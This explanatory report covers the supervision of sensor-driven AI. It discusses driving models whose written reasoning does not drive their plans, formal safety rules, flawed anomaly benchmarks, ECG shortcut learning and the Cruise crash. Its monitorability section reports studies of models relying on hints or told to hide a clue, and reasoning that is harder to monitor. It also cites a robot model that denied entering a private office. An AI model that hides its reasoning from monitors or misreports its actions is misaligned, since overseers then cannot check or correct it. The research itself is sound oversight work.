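AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated decision, including in 187 of 202 scenes on a second dataset. But deleting the text changed the path more than rewriting the decision did. The text therefore seems to describe the plan fairly accurately without being its main cause. The text and the plan may both come from the same source, such as the images or the driving instruction AutoVLA receives. A supervisor who corrected the text could not rely on the car to follow the correction.

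The two Alpamayo models responded more to a rewritten decision, yet their stated direction predicted where the path ended no better than chance. This may be partly because the test looked only at the end of the path. A car that moved left around a truck as stated, then returned to its lane or followed a bend to the right, might count as contradicting its stated direction. The percentages also need some caution, because even a model that followed its text exactly might score fairly low. Moving to the other side of a lane is a small change compared with driving blind.

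Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning never treated the removed object as present, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new reasoning.

A model can also get better at driving without getting better at explaining. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes. The version with extra training that rewards good driving often planned more accurate paths, even when its reasoning was no better or was worse.

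They then tried training for consistency directly. A second model, Pinocchio, checked five links between the scene, description, justification, decision and path, and they rewarded the driving model when these matched. All five links held in 61% of cases, up from 43% for a model trained only on path accuracy, but the average path error grew by about 4%.

The improvement was less convincing in emergencies. Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one case, a model's written explanation was that it should slow down for a cyclist, but its plan was to speed up. The Pinocchio-trained model recognised the hazard and responded for the right reason in only 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes. The artificial images were unlike anything in the models' training, so the test may understate how well they would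 respond to real hazards.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistent text can still be an explanation added to a decision the model made some other way. They treat driving as a test case for robots in general, but neither they nor Manalu and colleagues tested other kinds of robot, such as mechanical arms.

Long written reasoning is also too slow for driving in real time, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models. Some developers therefore train a model on written reasoning and then move that reasoning into its internal calculations. This makes the model faster, but nobody can then read its reasoning to check that it hasn't changed.

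### Reasoning without words

A model that doesn't write out its reasoning is not always harder to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues compared language models that reason in text with models that reason in internal numbers. They asked each model questions with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020". If the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they counted the model as relying on the hint. They then tested whether various monitors could detect this reliance using only the version with the hint.

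The most consistently successful monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which worked well for both types of model. Reading the written reasoning worked about as well for mathematics, because a model that had copied the answer often wrote steps that did not lead to it. It worked less well for common-sense questions, where many reasons can plausibly support the same answer. The task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words.

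These models had only about a billion parameters, and Ferreira and colleagues had trained them to rely on hints, so the results may not apply to larger models that develop such habits by themselves. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) also reports mixed results. It studied models that pass each word through the same layers several times, which allows more calculation without more text. One model was told to hide a clue it had used. On logic questions, a score for how often its reasoning revealed the clue fell from 78% to 42% when the number of passes doubled from four to eight. The scores hardly changed on five of the eight tasks, and looped models were not clearly harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size.

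The largest models may still be getting harder to supervise by reading their reasoning. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced models, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If written reasoning becomes less informative, language models will lose part of their advantage over sensor models, and supervisors of both will need other methods.

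A probe could work for both, since a heart-rate network has activations even though it produces no text. But Ferreira and colleagues could train theirs because they knew, for every question, whether the hint had changed the answer. To build a probe that detects when an ECG model is relying on interference from a particular machine, a developer would first need many recordings for which someone had established that the model was relying on it.

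## Writing safety rules for sensor-driven systems

People state safety rules in words such as "gentle" or "too hot", but a sensor-driven system works with forces and temperatures. Someone has to choose a measurement to represent each idea, then turn a requirement about that measurement into a rule a computer can check. People make mistakes at both steps and are poor at spotting a bad rule afterwards. In one experiment, participants misjudged more than half of the formal rules they saw, and reading the rules in English did not significantly help.

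### From a warm bath to a temperature range

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) is set in an imagined care home in 2036, where humanoid robots make beds and fetch water. It opens with the request "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." A human carer would probably dip an elbow in the water and ask the resident, but a robot's designers have to make at least four decisions in advance. The temperatures in this table are illustrative.

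| Decision | Possible choice | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which channel | A thermometer in the tap | The tub may already hold hotter water |
| Which threshold | 38 to 41 °C | Some people find 38 °C chilly |
| For how long | While the resident is in the bath | The robot tops up a cooling bath with scalding water, and the average stays in range |
| For whom | Every resident | Someone with no feeling in their feet will not notice that the thermometer is faulty |

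Handling a patient gently is harder to specify, because no sensor measures gentleness. Designers could limit the robot's grip force, its pressure on the skin, the speed of its arm or how long it holds the patient, but a robot could stay within any one of these limits and still be rough. The readings are also ambiguous, since a sudden rise in grip force could mean the robot is squeezing or the patient is pulling away.

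People leave things out even when they write rules about their own preferences. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants specified how a robot should arrange objects, and most did not think their specification captured what they meant. Their demonstrations reflected each part of the intended rule more often than their formal specifications or written instructions did.

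Software can learn formal rules from such demonstrations. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists this as the main alternative to writing the rules directly. But a nurse who demonstrates a gentle grip on one patient shows only what suited that patient, and the software has to guess which features of the grip mattered. Designers can also derive formal requirements from an analysis of hazards, as *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) does for a robot that helps people dress.

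### Signal temporal logic

Once designers have chosen a measurement, they still have to write the rule in a form that a computer can check. A common choice is signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what a signal must do over time. Its main operators are G ("globally", or always), F ("finally", or eventually) and U (until), each with a time window. With times in seconds, two rules for the bath could be:

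G[0, 600] (temperature ≤ 41)

F[0, 600] (temperature ≥ 38)

The first is true if the water stays at or below 41 °C throughout the next ten minutes. The second is true if the water reaches 38 °C at least once in that time.

Writing a formula forces people to settle questions that English leaves open. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) gives a requirement for a car's automatic gearbox. During the next 27 time units, whenever the car's speed is above 50, the engine should be below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) "in three time units". That could mean at some point within three units or throughout all three, which are different formulas (the arrow means "if ... then"):

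G[0, 27] (speed > 50 → F[0, 3] (rpm < 3000))

G[0, 27] (speed > 50 → G[0, 3] (rpm < 3000))

A formula can also be precise and wrong. Suppose a designer wants to keep the resident out of the bath until the water is cool enough, and writes:

(resident is out of the bath) U (temperature ≤ 41)

The thermometer in an empty tub reads about 20 °C, so the water counts as cool enough before the robot turns on the tap. The formula sets no limits after that moment, so the robot could fill the tub with water at 50 °C and lower the resident into it without breaking the rule. A safer version is G (resident is in the bath → temperature ≤ 41), which applies at every moment.

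STL can also measure how comfortably a signal meets a rule. Researchers call this margin robustness. Suppose a robot's grip sensor gives four readings of 12, 18, 24 and 19 newtons, and the rule is "always below 25". The margin at each moment is 25 minus the force, and the margin for the whole rule is the smallest of these:

min(25 − 12, 25 − 18, 25 − 24, 25 − 19) = min(13, 7, 1, 6) = 1 newton

If the third reading had been 27, the margin would have been −2, and a negative margin means the signal broke the rule. For an "eventually" rule, the software takes the largest value instead of the smallest. "Eventually above 15" gives −3, 3, 9 and 4 for the original readings, so its margin is 9. When both rules have to hold, the overall margin is the smaller of the two margins, 1 newton.

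A margin of 1 newton is too small to rely on if the sensor can be wrong by 2. Margins in different units are also hard to combine. If a robot is 1 newton from breaking its grip rule and half a degree from breaking its bath rule, nobody can say which is closer to danger without deciding how many newtons matter as much as one degree.

A rule that must always hold is a strict standard for a machine that moves all day. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. If even one of those mistakes were a grip above 25 newtons, the robot would have broken the rule that day. Designers therefore also need to decide how often a robot may break a rule, and they must measure its results to find out whether it stays within that limit.

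### Harm within the rules

The robot with readings of 12, 18, 24 and 19 newtons followed its rule, but it may still have injured the patient. A padded palm that spreads 24 newtons over 40 square centimetres applies 0.6 newtons to each square centimetre. If a hard fingertip applies the same force to one square centimetre, the pressure is 40 times as high, enough to bruise or tear fragile skin. And if the sensor takes one reading per second, a jolt of 60 newtons that lasts a tenth of a second could fall between two readings.

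A robot that never touches the patient would also satisfy the rule "always below 25", even if the patient fell because nobody was holding them. Engineers therefore distinguish safety (nothing bad happens) from liveness (the system eventually does its job). Designers can fix each of these problems with a pressure sensor, faster sampling or an extra "eventually" rule, but only if someone thinks of the problem first.

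*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a safety component built for a real robot that inspects nuclear sites. The researchers formally verified that the component stops the robot when the robot gets too close to an obstacle. They point out that stopping is not always safe, because the robot may stop in a hazardous place. Their guarantee also mainly covers the component's own decisions, not the whole robot's behaviour in the real world.

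### Judging rules in a simple game

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people notice when a rule allows a bad outcome. Of the 62 adults who took part, 13 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving what they will do. Participants saw maps of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a set of STL rules for the blue team's robots. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved.

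For each set of rules, participants judged whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some plans that followed them could lose, or no plan could follow them at all. Each person judged 30 cases, after instructions and practice questions with feedback. They were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33%. Half of the rule sets did guarantee a win, so a person who approved every set without reading it would have scored about 50%.

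Participants were much better at recognising good rules than bad ones. When the rules allowed blue to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without searching for a losing one. Approving a bad rule is the worse mistake for safety because it can put a dangerous machine into use, while rejecting a good rule wastes time.

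The rules appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols are probably not the main difficulty. To answer correctly, participants had to work out every path that the rules left open, even when the rules were in English.

Other formats may work better. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), participants understood rules more accurately and quickly when the rules were split into layers. However, the study had only 25 participants, all with a technical background, and the researchers excluded those who scored poorly.

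Familiarity with formal methods helped a little in the capture-the-flag study. But people with that background were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A manager therefore could not use an expert's confidence to decide which rules to recheck.

Siu and colleagues also searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that described temporal logic rules as interpretable to people. None of the 25 had tested this on anyone other than its own authors. The search covered one database, so it may have missed some tests, but researchers clearly made this claim often and with little evidence.

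The game differs from real engineering. The task was new to everyone, and an engineer who had worked with one robot for years might notice dangers that a newcomer would miss. But real rules are often much longer than the ones in the experiment, which had at most 49 symbols, and real obstacles move.

In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people search harder. They gave 55 people a similar game with only two possible answers, valid and invalid. Some participants had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a rule before calling it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it before calling it invalid. In one group, software rejected any path that broke the rule.

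| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance (50%), but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing may even have misled people about the bad rules. Those who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rule, presumably because they found three ways to win and concluded that there was no way to lose. One participant described the better approach of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and checking whether the rules would let it get caught.

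### Common misreadings

Some errors come from the temporal operators themselves. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language that applies the same operators to a series of separate steps, without numerical signals. The study began after a robotics researcher made a mistake while explaining LTL in a talk, and an audience with some knowledge of the subject did not notice.

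Greenman and colleagues surveyed three classes of university students and 29 researchers who had used LTL. In the later surveys, which included the researchers, people did better at reading formulas than at writing them.

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating LTL into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Translating English into LTL | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

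The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". For example, an engineer who wants a robot arm to stop whenever a person is close might write "person is close → arm stops". Without G, the "always" operator, in front, the formula applies only to the first moment of the recording. If nobody is close at that moment, the formula is satisfied whatever the arm does later. The mistake is easy to make because an English speaker would naturally read the same words as a rule that always applies.

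Readers often misunderstood "until". In LTL, "the door stays locked until the alarm stops" is false if the alarm never stops, even if the door stays locked forever. Half of the students in the 2021 class missed this at least once when translating formulas into English. A monitor based on the door formula would report a violation even though the door had stayed safely locked.

The students had studied LTL for only a few weeks, and some had trouble with the notation in one of the surveys, so experienced engineers would probably make fewer errors. But specialists have also found gaps between their formulas and their intentions. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents STL versions of the driving scenarios in an international safety standard. The researchers refined their formulas with a tool that generates example signals and plots the results, and they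 found it useful even though they had a background in logic.

Training might reduce these errors. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor that targets the known misunderstandings. Designers can also avoid teaching the logic. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool that lets lay users search for examples of an AI system's behaviour by filling in a fixed pattern from drop-down menus. The fixed pattern prevents many mistakes, but it limits the questions users can ask.

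### Language models as translators

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) tested whether language models could write the formulas instead. Seven models were given 500 requirements that experts had written for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The best models translated about 89% correctly on the first attempt. Ye and Yin argue that better models alone will not fix the rest, because people often leave out a threshold or a time limit, which no translator can recover.

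Their system therefore translates each formula back into English so that the user can accept or correct it. In one example, the user wanted a blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. A small model wrote F[0, 300] (blind is closed), which the system translated as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objected, and the model replaced F with G.

With this feedback, the four strongest models reached between 98% and 99.2%. Another language model acted as the user in that test, but experts checked 634 of the formulas it accepted and found only five wrong. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real people, who accepted a formula within ten rounds in 202 of them. The three smallest models accounted for 72 of the 78 failures, so real users rarely had trouble with the stronger ones.

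English made little difference in the capture-the-flag game but helped in this study, probably because users only had to compare a sentence with what they had meant, rather than work out everything the rule would allow. A carer could confirm that "the grip force is always below 25 newtons" matches their request without knowing whether 25 newtons hurts. The system can catch a wrong operator or a missing time limit, but it cannot check whether grip force was the right thing to measure.

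As Ye and Yin acknowledge, accepting a restatement also does not prove that the formula is right. People may approve restatements too readily, as they did with rules in the game. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers two further aids for people who cannot read formulas: a short explanation that links each part of the formula to the original requirement, and a drawing of the formula as a timeline.

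### Exact checks and simulation

Supporters of formal rules can argue that people shouldn't have to check them by eye. In the capture-the-flag game, a computer could have checked whether each rule guaranteed a win, because the researchers had defined winning exactly. Hurley and colleagues accept this, but they used winning to stand in for intentions that are much harder to define, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". People's judgement therefore matters most where nobody has precisely defined the harm, since software can do the checking elsewhere.

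Engineers use STL from design and testing through to live monitoring, according to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025). Once they have a rule for grip force, they can simulate thousands of grips with different patients and sensor errors, and the software will apply the same standard to each one. The software can also use the margin to choose what to simulate next. If a slightly heavier patient reduces the margin from 8 newtons to 3, the software can try still heavier patients, although no run has broken the rule yet.

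Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people the runs with the smallest margins, so that they judge concrete near-failures instead of formulas. They did not test this, but it would suit how people seem to think about rules, since participants had trouble imagining the losing cases themselves. The runs would not reveal a harm that the rule leaves out, such as pressure from a hard fingertip, unless a viewer happened to notice it in the simulation.

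Automatic checks can also detect events that people miss. *SafeStage* (2026) compared automatic safety checks with human reviewers on 240 videos of simulated robots. The checks flagged 99% of the runs that the reviewers labelled unsafe, and the reviewers agreed with about 96% of the flags. Some of the other flags may also have been correct, because brief contacts and small changes in position can be hard to see on video.

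A formal rule also makes disagreements more specific. Two engineers who disagree about what "gentle" means may misunderstand each other, but if one proposes a limit of 25 newtons and the other 15, they can look for evidence about injuries.

A proof that a robot will follow a rule depends on several assumptions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that translates an instruction in everyday language into a formal rule and builds a plan to satisfy it. The plan is correct only if the translation is right, the system has matched the words to the right objects, and the robot's actions have the effects its model predicts. For example, a robot told to avoid the glass table can follow a proven plan and still hit it if the system has identified the wrong table.

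### Rules in ordinary words

Robots that run on language models can also take rules in ordinary English. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a set of safety tests for robot arms, gives models the same task with a plain-language rule, with a formula or with no rule. In one task, the robot must close a hinged jar that holds a can of beans and then carry the jar across a table. The plain-language rule requires the jar to stay on the table until it is closed, and never to tip or fall. The formula expresses the same rule with terms such as "jar_upright" and "jar_closed".

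Ordinary language has advantages. Most people could read the jar rule and object to it, for example because it doesn't mention a hand resting near the hinge. A broad instruction can also cover cases that nobody listed. "Don't hurt the patient" covers pressing lightly on a fresh wound, which "always below 25 newtons" would allow. But no software can calculate exactly whether a robot has obeyed such an instruction, so the model has to decide what counts as hurting someone.

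The formula is only as precise as its definition of "upright", which someone has to choose. A simulator has the jar's exact angle and can compare it with a limit, such as 20 degrees, but a real robot has to estimate the angle from its cameras. If the estimate is wrong, the robot can break either version of the rule while treating the jar as upright.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when given written descriptions of the situations, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

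Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so these figures do not measure how often a robot would do this in a home. They show that a model can apply a rule correctly to a written scene but fail to apply it to one it has to perceive. Misperception does not explain every failure. Another model, Fable 5.1, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

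Researchers quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* argue that efforts to align chatbots with human values do not cover the physical context a robot has to understand, such as whether it is safe to use a crosswalk. When someone describes a scene with a child and a knife to a chatbot, they have already identified both. A robot has to identify them from its sensor data before it can apply any rule about them.

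Designers can combine plain instructions for the model with numerical limits that separate software enforces. A limit of 25 newtons on every grip would restrict the force on a patient's arm even if the model mistook the arm for a rolled-up towel. But the robot may need a firmer grip to carry a full pot of soup, and if the limit depends on what the robot is holding, the software has to rely on the model to identify the object.

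## Auditing data, tests and accidents

A system can follow every rule its designers wrote and still have learned from bad data, or hurt someone in a way no rule covers, so outside auditors may need to examine its training data, tests or accident records. This is difficult with sensor data, partly because a wrong label often looks like a right one. Dozens of papers compared algorithms on the same New York taxi data before two researchers pointed out that its labels left out at least seven unusual events. When a driverless car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, a camera recorded it, but only the car's logs could show why it had moved.

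### Wrong labels in signals

An auditor can check hundreds of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" in an hour and catch most of the mistakes. Text takes longer, but anyone who reads an angry complaint can see that "positive review" is the wrong label. To check a trace of wrist movement labelled "washing hands", the auditor needs other evidence, such as a video, because a trace of kneading dough can look much the same.

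The best-known dispute about such labels concerns anomaly detectors, which look for unusual stretches of a time series, such as those caused by a failing pump or an abnormal heartbeat. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are shared datasets in which somebody has marked the anomalies. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined four popular benchmarks, including one from Yahoo and one from NASA. They argue that most of the series in them have serious flaws, and that much of the field's apparent progress may therefore be an illusion.

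Some of the wrong labels are easy to see on a plot. In one Yahoo series, the line goes flat, and the labels mark one point on the flat stretch as an anomaly and another as normal, although nothing changes between them. In another, a one-point drop is labelled as an anomaly, but an almost identical drop is not. A NASA series from a Mars mission freezes three times, but only one freeze has a label. A detector that found all three would be scored as raising two false alarms.

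Numenta's taxi data covers demand in New York from July 2014 to January 2015. It has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that stood out just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and street protests. They also think the clocks changing on the same day caused the "marathon" anomaly. A detector that found the protests and Labor Day but none of the five labelled events would have scored zero.

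Wu and Keogh acknowledge that whoever labelled the data may have had information that is not in the files. For example, engineers may have planned two of the three freezes in the Mars data. A reader can therefore see from a plot that two labels are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The taxi labels are easier to check than the spacecraft labels because anyone can look up the dates in a calendar.

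These findings are also evidence that people can read signals. According to Wu and Keogh, anyone who plots the data can see the flaws, and the whole taxi series fits on one screen. They suspect that some researchers rarely looked at the data and went straight to the scores. Part of the problem was therefore neglect, which better habits could fix.

### Easy tests and newer benchmarks

Many of the tests were also too easy. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series with a single line of code, which flags a reading if the jump from the previous one is unusually large:

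jump > u × (average of nearby jumps) + c × (standard deviation of nearby jumps) + b

Here u switches the average off (0) or on (1), while c and b set how large a jump has to be to count. The comparison favors the one-liner, because the researchers used the answers to find the best settings for each series. But we can learn little about whether a complicated neural network is any good from a test that such a simple rule can pass.

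Many of the Yahoo anomalies also came near the end of a series, so a detector that always flagged the last reading would often have been right. In a few NASA series, anomalies made up more than half of the test data, although anomalies are supposed to be rare.

Wu and Keogh built a replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, with exactly one anomaly per series. A detector only has to locate the anomaly, so its score is the percentage of series it gets right. They often checked the labels against a second, clearer signal. For example, the anomaly in one recording of a patient's pulse is subtle, but an ECG recorded at the same time shows an abnormal heartbeat at that point and nowhere else.

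They created other anomalies themselves. In a recording of someone with a limp, they replaced one right-foot step with a step from the weaker left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers found the altered step after looking carefully. This suggests that people can spot an irregularity in a clean, repetitive signal, although ten volunteers and one recording are not much evidence.

Later researchers accepted much of this criticism but not all of the proposed fixes. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, calls it unrealistic to assume that anomalies appear only once in a series. It uses TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark by Liu and Paparrizos that corrects inconsistent labels and makes more realistic assumptions about how anomalies occur. A survey, *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), agrees that most popular datasets are unsuitable and identifies other suspicious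 labels, such as a single "normal" reading between two anomalous ones. But it argues that anomalies near the end of a series may be natural, since machines usually work normally before they fail.

The rule of one anomaly per series makes scores easy to understand, but it doesn't test whether a detector avoids false alarms when a series has no anomaly. Wu and Keogh accept this and say researchers should test it separately.

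Many older studies scored detectors with point adjustment, which credits them with a whole anomaly if they flag any reading within it. In one dataset described in *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, a single anomaly lasts about 35,000 readings and makes up around 65% of anomalous readings. A detector that flagged one reading in a thousand at random would almost certainly hit it, and point adjustment would credit it with all 35,000. *PaAno* drops point adjustment for reasons like this.

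### Models that learn the wrong pattern

Even with correct labels, a model can learn something irrelevant. Suppose two hospitals each provide 1,000 ECGs to train a model that detects weak hearts. The first hospital treats many heart patients, and 400 of its ECGs come from people with weak hearts, compared with 50 at the second. The hospitals also use different ECG machines, which filter the signal slightly differently.

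A model could learn to recognise the first hospital's machine and ignore the heart. It would flag 400 of the 450 patients with weak hearts (89%) and clear 950 of the 1,550 others (61%). Given one patient with a weak heart and one without, it would rank them correctly about 75% of the time, counting ties as half correct. At a third hospital with only one type of machine, it would do no better than chance.

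An auditor might notice a hospital's name in the corner of each photograph, but few people would notice a difference in filtering on an ECG. An auditor who knew which machine had made each recording could find the problem without reading any of them, by testing the model on one hospital at a time. The model would give every patient at that hospital the same answer, which would show that it was only telling the hospitals apart. The auditor therefore needs good records of where the data came from more than the ability to read it.

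Real ECG models often do worse at new hospitals. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Disease Diagnosis* (Velandia, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to detect weak pumping of the heart from more than 136,000 ECGs paired with ultrasound scans. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 96.5% of the time in internal tests, but 84.8% on outside data. An auditor would expect this drop if the model had partly relied on signs of which machine or hospital recorded the ECG, but the drop doesn't prove that it did.

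The patients may also have been different. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reports that another such model did worse in European patients who had a fast heartbeat, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex. A hospital with more of these patients would get worse results even with identical machines. However, accuracy does not always fall in external tests. A model for a different type of heart failure scored about 87% both internally and externally.

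Some of a model's apparent mistakes may be early warnings. Shaulian and colleagues describe patients whom a model flagged while their hearts were still pumping normally, but who were more likely than others to develop weak pumping later. An auditor who counted them all as false alarms would underestimate the model, and would need years of medical records to discover the error.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

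On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath.

Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes of the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their findings into a single timeline.

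Several versions of the evidence circulated in the first day, and they did not all include the dragging.

| Evidence | What it included | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 14-second video | The Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her in front of the taxi | Cruise staff, police |
| 21-second slowed version | The same events, up to about the moment the taxi hit her | Journalists |
| 45-second video from nine cameras | The whole crash, including the dragging | Cruise staff and officials, some over a poor connection |
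| Vehicle logs | Speeds, detections, predictions and decisions | Cruise engineers, later Exponent |

A lay viewer could see the dragging on the full video, because a camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs. But it appeared in only one of nine panels. One executive who showed the video to the mayor's office told Quinn Emanuel that she had not noticed the dragging. Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself", so they didn't mention the dragging in their first meetings with regulators. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

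A contractor at the scene had seen a trail of blood and understood, without sensor data, that the taxi had moved. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from the car's recorded path that it had moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath, and told colleagues. Regulators were left uninformed mainly because people who already knew did not tell them, rather than because people could not read the data.

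The logs were essential for explaining why the taxi had moved. The table lists the main events, with times in seconds before or after the taxi hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
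| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull forward |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds makes the software stop the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The software was designed to pull over after a side impact, but after a frontal collision of this kind it should have made an emergency stop. Exponent found that the lidar could barely detect the woman just before the impact, because the taxi's body blocked its view, and that the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software also briefly detected her legs under the taxi but did not classify them as part of a person.

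Nobody could have worked out the side-impact error or the map error from the video. Exponent used Cruise's software to view the data and met Cruise's engineers many times. It said it could not guarantee that the data it received was complete. The public version of Exponent's report has many passages blacked out.

Even so, the published version had enough detail for an outsider to disagree with it. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman. At night, a driver typically needs 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which is at least 3.1 seconds in total, but the taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

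Koopman replies that the taxi could have done better. Exponent itself calculated that the taxi would have avoided her completely if it had requested braking as soon as she landed in its lane. Earlier, the taxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was walking across its lane, which may have broken a California traffic rule. Exponent and Koopman agree that an attentive human would not have driven on after the impact.

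Koopman made these points using only the published text and graphs, so readable summaries of logs can support technical debate. But these summaries contain only what the company and its consultants chose to publish. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

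### Which records the rules require

California updated its rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026). The last draft of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a data recorder that stores information about the status and operation of the sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. In the Cruise crash, that period would have included the Nissan's impact and the taxi's late braking, but not the dragging, which began 1.83 seconds after the collision. The definition also covers only the sensors, not the decisions the software based on their data. Exponent could explain the dragging because Cruise's cars had recorded much more than this.

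Companies must also regularly send figures to the DMV, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles driven. To get a permit to deploy its cars, a company must submit a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, so an expert could read the data for officials who cannot read it themselves.

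Companies must report serious driverless car crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, but they do not have to attach the logs. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives them five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates or a vehicle needs towing. The report form has a field for what data is available, and NHTSA can demand more information if it investigates.

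Most of the form is public, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. An outsider looking for the cause would probably want the description most.

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. The Cruise case gives some support to this criticism of the short deadline. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging, although Koopman notes that more than 100 people at the company knew about it by the time Cruise met regulators.

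### Judging safety by results

The strongest objection to the argument about unreadable data is that people can judge a system by its results, as they can with Waymo's crash figures. In this approach, called outcome testing, people measure how often a system succeeds or fails, without reading its inputs or reasoning.

AI hurricane forecasts suit the method especially well. If a model predicts where a storm will be in three days, forecasters can measure the error in kilometres three days later, without knowing which pressure readings the model relied on. They can also compare the model with older ones over a whole season, learning from every forecast and not only the disastrous ones.

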